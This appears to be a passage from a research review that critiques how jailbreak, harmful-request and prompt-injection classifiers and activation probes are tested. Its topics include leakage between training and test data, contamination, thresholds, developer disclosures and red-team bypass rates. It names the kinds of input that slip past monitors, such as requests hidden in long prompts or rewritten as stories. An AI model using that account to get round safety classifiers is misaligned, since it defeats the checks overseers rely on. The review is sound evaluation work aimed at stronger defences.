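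Results within a single dataset avoid this problem. On five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out of training. Fomin fixed the threshold at 0.5, which affects accuracy, but a poor threshold doesn't explain the largest losses. On jayavibhav, accuracy fell by 25 points when the dataset was held out, and choosing the best threshold would have raised F1 by less than a point.

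Different labelling standards are harder to rule out. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) combined 16 public benchmarks to test their company's detector and checked for near-identical prompts with conflicting labels in different datasets. They call such conflicts the most common hidden data-quality problem in combined benchmarks. Fomin found no malicious prompts that appeared in two datasets, so his data doesn't have the most obvious contradictions. Still, one dataset's creators may count an attempt to change a chatbot's persona as an attack while another's count it as play. To measure the effect of such differences, people would have to relabel a sample from every dataset by one standard, which Fomin did not do.

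Other features of the experiment make the held-out scores too high. About 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies of harmless prompts in other datasets, so some held-out prompts had copies in the training data. For each model, Fomin also chose which layer of activations to report partly by its accuracy on held-out datasets. And the language models themselves may have trained on these public benchmarks, although without the probe's labels. (For released injection detectors, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap between training and test data directly.)

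These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their net effect. The losses on individual datasets are large enough to show that cross-validation inflates the score of a detector meant for prompts in general. The pooled gap of 8 to 16.5 points is a poor estimate of what a particular company would lose, because the company's traffic will resemble some training datasets and not others.

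### Nine jailbreak sources, split two ways

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, used prompts from nine public sources to compare a random split with a source split for classifiers that read the text itself. For the random split, they mixed all nine sources and used 70% of the prompts for training. For the source split, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five.

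| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, source split | Recall, random split | Recall, source split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.955 | 0.270 |
| LightGBM on word and character counts | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.959 | 0.260 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.941 | 0.060 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.955 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.971 | 0.665 |

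The F1 columns aren't comparable, because malicious prompts make up 55% of the random split and 97% of the source split's test set. A rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985 on the source split, better than every classifier in the table. Recall is comparable, and it fell for all five classifiers. It fell much less for the fine-tuned language models than for the classifiers that count words or characters.

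The source split's test set has only 100 harmless prompts, all from one source, so it can't give a precise false positive rate. The published scores imply that Gemma wrongly flagged more than 20% of these prompts, compared with about 2.5% of harmless prompts under the random split.

The split also changed the task, because the training sources consist largely of jailbreaks, while held-out sources such as AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly plain harmful requests. A classifier that has learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks may miss these plain requests. That is a failure for a company that wants to block both, but it is not evidence that the classifier would miss new jailbreaks.

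When Majhi and colleagues trained Gemma on the random split's training set and tested it on the source split's test set, its F1 was 0.997 instead of 0.795. But the random split had put about 70% of the prompts from the five "held-out" sources into the training set, so most of the test prompts were in Gemma's training data. A sixth classifier, based on a small model called Mamba, had a recall of 0.975 on the source split. The researchers trained one version of it for all their tests, apparently on data that included the held-out sources, so that score doesn't show that Mamba generalises better.

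### Probes with one dataset for each label

The most extreme failures come from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless one, so knowing the dataset was the same as knowing the label. The harmless training prompts in this table came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions:

| Model and malicious training set | Accuracy on the training datasets' own test prompts | Accuracy on Dolly (harmless) | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
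|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A recall near zero suggests that the probe relied on a feature that indicated the wrong class in the new data. Grammar is a plausible candidate. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would class AdvBench as harmless. DREBIN failed in the same way when researchers swapped the app stores that its malicious and harmless apps came from.

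Wang and colleagues tested whether probes relied on phrasing by rewriting malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their phrasing. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Llama-3.1-8B probes trained on the original datasets still flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench as malicious. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the probes classified at least 96% of them correctly, so they had been reacting mostly to the phrasing.

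When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the language models whether each prompt was safe, every model identified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful. They blame the probing method for not using this ability. The training data may matter at least as much, because a probe can separate its two training sets without learning to detect harm if they differ in phrasing. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, which was trained on many more datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench prompts, although having HarmBench in the training data evidently helped.

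### Recall when false alarms must be rare

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets and three models, two of them newer. They compared the malicious prompts from each of nine datasets with one shared pool of harmless prompts. They also tried adding an instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and then reading the activations at the end of that instruction. These are averages over the nine datasets:

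| Model | AUC without the instruction | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, without the instruction | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 18% | 42% |

The Qwen probe had an AUC of 0.94 but missed 70% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. David and Fomin caution that scores from different probes are not on exactly the same scale, so the differences between instructions are more reliable than the absolute levels. Recall at such a strict threshold is also noisy. David and Fomin did not run a random split, so the table shows how well the probes transfer but not how much cross-validation would have inflated their scores.

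The added instruction raised AUC by 3 to 4 points for Llama and Gemma and by less than one point for Qwen. The gains for Llama and Gemma were larger than any that Fomin's seven remedies produced in the earlier study, although the measures differ. On Mosscap, however, the Qwen probe's recall fell from 14.9% to 0.5% with the instruction.

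## Do released guard models do worse on prompts from outside the public benchmarks?

Most released guard models do worse on prompts from outside the public benchmarks, some by a wide margin, but nobody has shown that training on the benchmarks is the main reason. Guard models are content classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba let anyone download theirs, but often don't reveal the training data, so outsiders can't control the split the way Fomin did, by leaving one dataset at a time out of training.

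Testers can compare how well a guard model does on new prompts and on prompts from a public benchmark. Prompts written after the model's release can't be in its training data, but benchmark prompts might be. If the model does equally well on both, its benchmark scores are probably sound. If it does worse on the new prompts, the reason may be contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them are in the training data. There are other possible reasons, and testers can't tell from the size of the drop which one is responsible.

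### 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The harmful public prompts are mostly well-known jailbreaks, with some open requests for things like malware. The new ones mostly avoid openly harmful words and present the request as part of someone's research, job or personal troubles.

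All nine models in the results table did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

However, the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts: 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything gets credit for the harmless prompts and so looks much better on the public set. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the harmless ones. Together, the published figures determine recall on each set to within a few points:

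| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
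| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy halved, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The top three models, by contrast, missed a far larger share of the new harmful prompts. Their detection rates also had the most room to fall, whereas LlamaGuard-3-8B already missed about four-fifths of well-known jailbreaks.

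Some of the new prompts that count as harmful look harmless. One category, which Young calls boundary cases, includes the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" The published error rates imply that guard models were supposed to block at least nine of the ten prompts in this category. Another category includes a customer's plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. A shop might want its chatbot to resist such pleas, but there is no reason for a general guard model to flag them as unsafe. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but that doesn't mean their labels matched the policies the models had learned.

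The new prompts are also few and similar. More than half belong to two categories, research and business framing, so this is close to a test on a handful of families. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set and acknowledges that the prompts may favour attack styles Young expected to succeed. Young suspects contamination but says the study can't prove it.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

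Once the mix of harmful and harmless items is accounted for, there are four main explanations for a drop like Qwen3Guard's. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contamination: the model trained on the public test items | It does better on items found in its training data than on other items from the same benchmark, and retraining without them lowers its score |
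| Harder items: the new prompts are difficult for any classifier | People, or models that never trained on the benchmark, also do worse on the new prompts |
| A different definition of harm: the labels follow another policy | The errors are concentrated on items whose labels conflict with the model's own policy, and relabelling by that policy removes them |
| A threshold set for other data: the model ranks items well but draws the line in the wrong place | AUC holds up while recall or F1 falls, and a threshold chosen on a separate sample of the new data restores the score |

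More than one of these explanations can be true. Young doesn't report AUC or relabel the prompts by each model's policy, so we can't tell from the study which ones are.

Qwen3Guard sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe, so its results depend heavily on whether "controversial" counts as a flag. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,195 requests from an internal test set at Reflection, an AI company. Going by the published scores, it caught about 86% of the harmful requests if "controversial" counted as a flag, and about 50% if it didn't. It flagged 29.3% of safe requests in the first case and 5.9% in the second. Some of the loss in Young's test could therefore depend on how that study treated "controversial" items.

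### The same policy on public and internal prompts

Ovalle and colleagues also provide a better comparison of public and unpublished prompts. They tested Reflection's own guard model, Iris, which had learned the company's policy in training, and gave six other models the policy in writing. They removed public benchmark items whose labels conflicted with it, then balanced each public set so that half of the items were harmful. On the internal set, 46% of the requests are harmful, so the mix can explain very little. The F1 scores for requests, out of 100, were:

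| Model | Type | Public benchmarks | Internal set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General-purpose | 93.2 | 88.5 | −4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General-purpose | 93.5 | 87.7 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General-purpose | 93.2 | 86.1 | −7.1 |
| Iris | Guard model | 94.9 | 88.8 | −6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Guard model | 83.6 | 74.7 | −8.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Guard model | 86.7 | 76.5 | −10.2 |
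| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Guard model | 90.6 | 73.5 | −17.1 |

The general-purpose models are a rough control, because their developers didn't build them to do well on moderation benchmarks. They lost 5 to 7 points, which suggests that the internal prompts are harder. That would make sense, since Reflection deliberately included borderline cases. The three guard models from other companies lost 9 to 17 points, and the extra loss could come from training too closely on public benchmarks or from a poor threshold. Iris's small drop is weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere, because Reflection wrote the policy, trained the model and built the internal set.

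Removing conflicting labels alone raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's average F1 on the public requests from 0.690 to 0.862. Two language models, DeepSeek and GLM, checked every public item against Reflection's policy, and the researchers dropped the 16% of requests where both disagreed with the benchmark's label. The 17-point gain isn't all due to differing definitions, because this filter also removes difficult items that both checkers got wrong. Using DeepSeek and GLM as checkers probably also inflates their own public scores and makes their drops in the table look too large.

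### A detector that scored 1.000 and then zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a more extreme case. A prompt-injection detector from the security company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of 200 prompts. They say the first set overlaps with public data and the detector had memorised such data. They take the zero to mean that the detector fails completely on attacks published after its release.

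The evidence for memorisation is weak. A language model wrote the 50 prompts for the GuardNet project. The researchers assume that these prompts resemble known attacks, but don't report searching ProtectAI's training data for them. The prompts may just have been easy, and even a perfect score on 50 items is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

JBB-Behaviors also tests a different task. It consists of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. One harmful request asks for an article falsely claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. This isn't an attempt to override a model's instructions, so a detector built for prompt injection is right to let it through.

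The claim about dates is also doubtful. *Passing the Test You Trained On* dates the detector to 2024, but JailbreakBench, the project behind JBB-Behaviors, appeared the same year, and Neves and colleagues give no dates that show which came first. The order wouldn't matter much anyway, because plain harmful requests are not a new kind of attack.

The detector's F1 of zero can't be right as described. Neves and colleagues say that they tried a range of thresholds and report the best F1. Half of the prompts are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, and a full search of thresholds would have found at least that. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so it ranked harmful requests slightly above harmless ones, but it gave nearly all of them scores below the thresholds tried. GuardNet, the researchers' own system, had an F1 of 0.714 on the same benchmark, only a little better than flagging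 everything.

ProtectAI's detector did poorly in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, which tested it on real injections planted in the data that simulated AI agents read. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 0.5% of the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and 10.1% in τ-bench. At its default threshold, it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench.

### When a new threshold seems to fix the problem

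A Polish guard model shows what a threshold problem looks like, and how a careless repair can mislead. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested their model on 520 prompts, all of them harmful. With the usual threshold of 0.5, its average F1 over five categories of harm was 0.493. They then used 172 of the prompts to rescale its scores and choose new thresholds, and F1 on the other 348 rose to 0.699. (Some categories have so few examples that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.80.)

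The repaired version was useless in practice because it flagged every safe text as crime. Its settings had been chosen on the prompts, about 97% of which involved crime and none of which were safe. When the researchers chose the settings on data that included safe text, the false positive rate fell to 5.5%, but F1 on the 520 prompts dropped back to 0.496. A new threshold supports the fourth explanation only if it restores the score without causing many false positives.

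### Specialist prompts from the developers of the winning model

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on prompts that require some knowledge of finance, medicine or law. One example is a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the reductions that financiers apply to the value of risky assets. General moderation services scored close to zero on these prompts, while the researchers' own model, ExpGuard, had an F1 of 93.3. The researchers conclude that such services are severely limited for specialist content.

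The same study contains a simpler explanation:

| Classifier | Specialist prompts | HarmBench | OpenAI's moderation benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.3 | 9.6 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 9.6 | 79.0 |
| Detoxify | 0.5 | 4.9 | 68.4 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 14.1 | 5.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 71.1 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 98.7 | 72.0 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 99.2 | 77.3 |

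The four services at the top of the table also do badly on the general harmful requests in HarmBench, so technical terms can't be the main problem. These services probably look for text that is itself hateful, sexual or violent, not for polite questions whose answers could cause harm. The near-zero scores mostly reflect this different definition of harm. WildGuard, a general guard model, does about as well on the specialist prompts as on six public benchmarks, where its F1 averages 84.2.

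ExpGuard's F1 is 8.9 points higher than WildGuard's, mostly because ExpGuard was trained on data made in the same way as the test set. For both the training and test data, GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, and three language models labelled the results. When Choi and colleagues left the specialist prompts out of the training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3, less than one point above WildGuard's.

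This is much like a random split of a single source. A separate procedure produced the harmless prompts by turning Wikipedia articles into questions, so a model could also learn to tell the two procedures apart. Specialist prompts from another team would give a fairer comparison.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by placing bets with several bookmakers, which the researchers say isn't always illegal. Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no specialists checked those in medicine or law.

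### Direct checks for contamination

Only someone with access to the training data, usually the developer, can test for contamination directly. Górski and colleagues had added the test set of PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, to their training pool, and noticed only when they searched for matches and found 899 of its 900 items. The model's F1 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, which they discarded as memorisation. On four other Polish benchmarks, after they removed any matching items, it scored between 0.56 and 0.67. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap, because those benchmarks define harm differently, but an outsider who saw only the 0.997 would have badly overestimated the model.

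A smaller overlap doesn't guarantee a high score. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026) found that at least 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a widely used safety benchmark, were also in their model's training data. The model's F1 on the benchmark's prompts was 0.82, and most of the 15 models they compared scored higher. An NVIDIA guard model, which they also flag for training data that overlaps with the benchmark, had the highest F1, 0.87, but several models with no known overlap scored 0.86.

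*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports the most informative check, on PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose developers published their training data. The data includes 1,116 emails, tables and pieces of code from the BIPIA benchmark, some of which contain injections. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of the BIPIA injections in the test, and 95.1% when the test used only attack texts absent from its training data. It caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a different benchmark.

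Having seen the exact attack texts therefore accounts for about three points. PIGuard does well on BIPIA mostly because the test items share a format and a generator with its training items, so deleting exact copies wouldn't make the test much more realistic.

A second comparison supports this. PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When the study placed the benchmark's attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had no detectable overlap with either in its training data. Its developers had trained it on similar-looking injections planted in documents and tool outputs.

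Searches for exact copies can also miss reworded ones. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) reports that few AdvBench prompts shared a long run of identical wording with the training data, but about 15% had a close paraphrase there. Retraining avoids some of this uncertainty. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for AI agents that was retrained without the examples whose tools were very similar to those in its benchmarks. Its scores didn't fall systematically.

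No such check seems to exist for Qwen3Guard, the model with the 57.2-point drop. Górski and colleagues included a smaller version in their comparison but couldn't audit its training data. Contamination may have contributed to the drop, but the PIGuard results suggest that a guard model can fail this badly on unfamiliar prompts without having memorised the benchmark.

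## What do AI developers disclose about how their classifiers were tested?

Some AI developers describe their test data well enough for readers to see how it differs from the training data, while others report little more than a score. The most informative tests hold out whole kinds of input from training, or use prompts by people whose work wasn't in the training data. Several companies report how often a classifier flags live traffic, which is good evidence about false alarms but not about missed attacks.

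Six documents from five companies show the range of what developers disclose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from Reflection, describe probes for detecting cyberattack requests. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model built for the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard,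 a pair of guard models that apply whatever policy the user supplies.

| Document | Training data | Test data | Harmful share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Synthetic text that language models wrote from a list of rules, plus harmless text | Jailbreak attempts, of which 5,681 use techniques kept out of training | All; harmless traffic tested separately |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Synthetic text made in the same way | About 7,000 exchanges by people whose work wasn't in the training data | All are attempts to get harmful answers; live traffic tested separately |
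| Kramár and colleagues | 3,175 prompts, including expert-curated attacks and real traffic | Nine sets of prompts, four of them of kinds absent from training | Separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts |
| Alfano and colleagues | Over a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work, from an automated attacker, vendors and deployment | Held-out work, with the same automated attacker as a source | Recall on harmful pieces, with the threshold set on harmless work |
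| Nandwana and colleagues | 384,233 examples, 45% of them synthetic | Public benchmarks and 2,872 examples of Roblox's own | 31% of Roblox's own set |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | An internal set and two public ones | Not disclosed |

Neither OpenAI nor Roblox gives dates for its test items, so readers can't tell whether those items are newer than the training data. The scores aren't necessarily inflated, since a company can test carefully and publish little about it.

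### Why a test set from the same generator resembles a random split

Suppose one company has a language model write 11,000 labelled prompts and sets aside 1,000 at random for testing. Another company has the same model write 10,000 prompts for training and, a week later, 1,000 more for testing, with the same instructions. The second company's test set is no more independent of its training data than the first's, because the same process produced the training and test prompts in both cases. Any technique that the model uses often will turn up in both the training and test prompts.

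Labels can cause the same problem. If one language model labels both the training and test sets and regularly mistakes some kind of harmless request for a harmful one, a classifier that learns the mistake will be scored as correct when it repeats it.

Reflection's training and test data both come from conversations in which an automated attacker, a language model, tries to get another model to help with harmful objectives. A separate language model divides each conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labels them. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Some of that 20-point lead may come from training the probe on the same attacker's style and the same labeller's judgements. The labeller leaves a chunk unlabelled when its answers conflict, so the test omits the most doubtful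 cases.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from an outside vendor, Gray Swan. The probe cut the estimated share of attacks that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is better evidence because the automated attacker didn't produce these attacks. But Gray Swan had also supplied some of the starting material for the training data, and attackers in a replay can't change their prompts in response to the probe.

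### Holding out techniques and people

Sharma and colleagues noticed that their training and test data overlapped. They had varied the training prompts by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and some test prompts had been changed in the same ways. They therefore built a subset of 5,681 attempts from techniques they had kept out of training. The model with classifiers blocked over 95% of these attempts, and the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

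This is close to a family split, but the attempts cover just ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their test collection as possible, within limits on false positives. But adjusting two thresholds on thousands of prompts probably didn't raise the score much.

Cunningham and colleagues instead tested only on exchanges from red-teamers (people who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses) whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognising a familiar person's habits, as the hate-speech classifiers did with a few prolific authors. The test and training exchanges could still share techniques, because different red-teamers can use the same published ones.

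About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against their best probe. That isn't a miss rate, because some attacks fail even when there is no classifier. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of earlier red-team prompts against a model with no safety training, only about 16% got a sufficiently detailed harmful answer.

Cunningham and colleagues then combined the probe with a second classifier and chose the weight of each using the test set. This inflates the combined score, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

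### Holding out kinds of input

Kramár and colleagues describe their split in the most detail. Their harmless training prompts include traffic from one Google product, and their test traffic comes from another. They trained mainly on short prompts, then measured errors separately on several kinds of attack. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they asked to classify each prompt.

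| Attacks | In the probes' training data? | Missed by a standard probe | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several messages | Yes, 41 examples | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Inside very long prompts | No | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as part of a story | No | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

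The standard probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short request among hundreds of thousands of words of code can have little effect on the score. A test on short prompts alone would have missed this weakness. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, which solves most of the problem. But the researchers picked it after seeing test results, so its 3.0% result may be slightly too favorable.

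Unfamiliar input wasn't always harder for the probes. Both caught known jailbreaks more often than the short attacks they had trained on. Gemini 2.5 Flash hadn't trained on the probes' data, but it also did worse on the story versions, so part of the probes' failure on them comes from the difficulty of the prompts.

According to an appendix, the researchers made 2,147 long attack prompts by placing short harmful requests inside code. They then compared the requests with the training data and excluded the 1,711 prompts (80%) that contained a request that matched, leaving 436. Without this check, the test would have measured whether the probe recognised familiar requests in longer prompts. Nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the final test set probably had 231 prompts and the selected probe missed seven.

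### When the test follows the company's own rules

Language models generated the synthetic examples in Roblox's training data, while human red-teamers wrote the test prompts and policy experts labelled the answers. But the training and test sets both follow Roblox's own rules, because the synthetic examples were generated from the company's policy document.

Roblox Guard's F1 on this set was 79.6%. GPT-4o came second with 66.3%, and five other guard models scored between 3.5% and 55.5%. Nandwana and colleagues say their model reached this score without tuning for the task, but another of their experiments contradicts that. When they left out the synthetic data, the model's F1 fell to 20.3%, below the 47% that flagging every item would have scored.

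The low scores therefore mainly show that most of these models rarely flag what Roblox prohibits. About a third of the violations involve political figures, profanity, sensitive real-world events or attempts to direct users to other platforms, which many guard models are not designed to block. The 79.6% is a reasonable measure of how well the model enforces Roblox's rules, but not of how well it would enforce another company's.

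Roblox Guard trained on data from three public collections and came first on five of the six public benchmarks drawn from them. On six public benchmarks from other collections, it came first outright on two, tied for first on one, and came last on another. This pattern suggests some advantage on familiar sources, although competing models had trained on some of the same collections.

OpenAI discloses much less. Its report doesn't disclose what data gpt-oss-safeguard was trained on to classify content, how OpenAI separated that data from the test items, when the test items date from or how many are harmful. The larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test set, but an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy supplied. For example, a model that was 86% accurate on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%.

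The same report includes scores for the model before OpenAI trained it for classification. That training raised accuracy on the internal set from 32.5% to 46.3%, but raised F1 on a public set from 2022 only from 80.4% to 82.9%. The internal test may resemble the training data more closely, or the training may have taught the model to apply several policies at once, which only the internal test requires. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

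### Public data and live traffic

The public set dates from OpenAI's earlier work on moderation. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the researchers reported that classifiers trained on public data did poorly on the company's own traffic. They compared three training sets on the same sample of live traffic, using the area under the precision-recall curve:

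| Category | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 live examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The live examples helped far more than a larger number of synthetic ones, so the gain didn't come only from more data. Markov and colleagues note that live prompts were usually much longer than public examples, many of which came from Twitter or Wikipedia. An early version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

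The last column shows how the classifier performed on traffic from a source it had trained on. That was the right test for OpenAI's own use, but the classifier might have done worse for a customer with different traffic. Outsiders couldn't check the result because OpenAI couldn't share the live test data for privacy and legal reasons.

Live traffic is better for measuring false alarms than missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Since almost all queries are harmless, its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05% even if every flag was wrong, and establishing this limit didn't require labelling any queries.

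Recall is much harder to measure, because someone would have to find the harmful queries the classifier missed. In the 2022 study, only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats. To find 100 of them by random sampling, people would have had to read almost 600,000 prompts.

A low flag rate is also meaningful only if there is evidence that the same version catches attacks. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody got detailed answers to all ten target questions in more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming a prototype, but that prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 live conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, but the red-teamers had not attacked that version.

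Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system both ways. Most of the large improvement they report, from an earlier flag rate of 0.38% to 0.05%, came before the final design. In their comparison, the previous generation flagged 0.073% of live queries, and two intermediate systems flagged 0.038% and 0.036%.

### Red-teaming by outsiders

Red-teaming provides evidence that a fixed test set can't, because people adapt to the classifier in front of them. Cunningham and colleagues count serious bypasses, meaning attacks that got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions:

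| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| First intermediate system | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Second intermediate system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate comes from a single bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the second intermediate system's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 bypasses on average, so finding only one is little evidence of progress. If bypasses are independent, even the previous generation's rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The target questions and payments also changed between rounds.

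The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a way to get detailed answers to every question from the second intermediate system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Updates after release

Anthropic has since published figures on classifiers it changed after release. Its model Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, passes flagged requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards within days. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong.

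The new classifier scored 99% on a technique it was trained to block. Like the high scores of Sangfor's guard model after retraining on each threat, this shows that the fix worked but not how well the classifier would block the next technique. The announcement gives no figure for other techniques or for the increase in false positives.

A second update instead relaxed the restrictions on biology questions, almost all of which Anthropic had deliberately blocked at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, generated training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Much of that drop comes from the decision to allow more, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improved. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally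 catches harmful requests, but gives no miss rate.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early live data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, so up to 5% may have had one. That upper limit is much higher than the 0.05% of queries flagged on Sonnet 4.5, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers were deliberately broader. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

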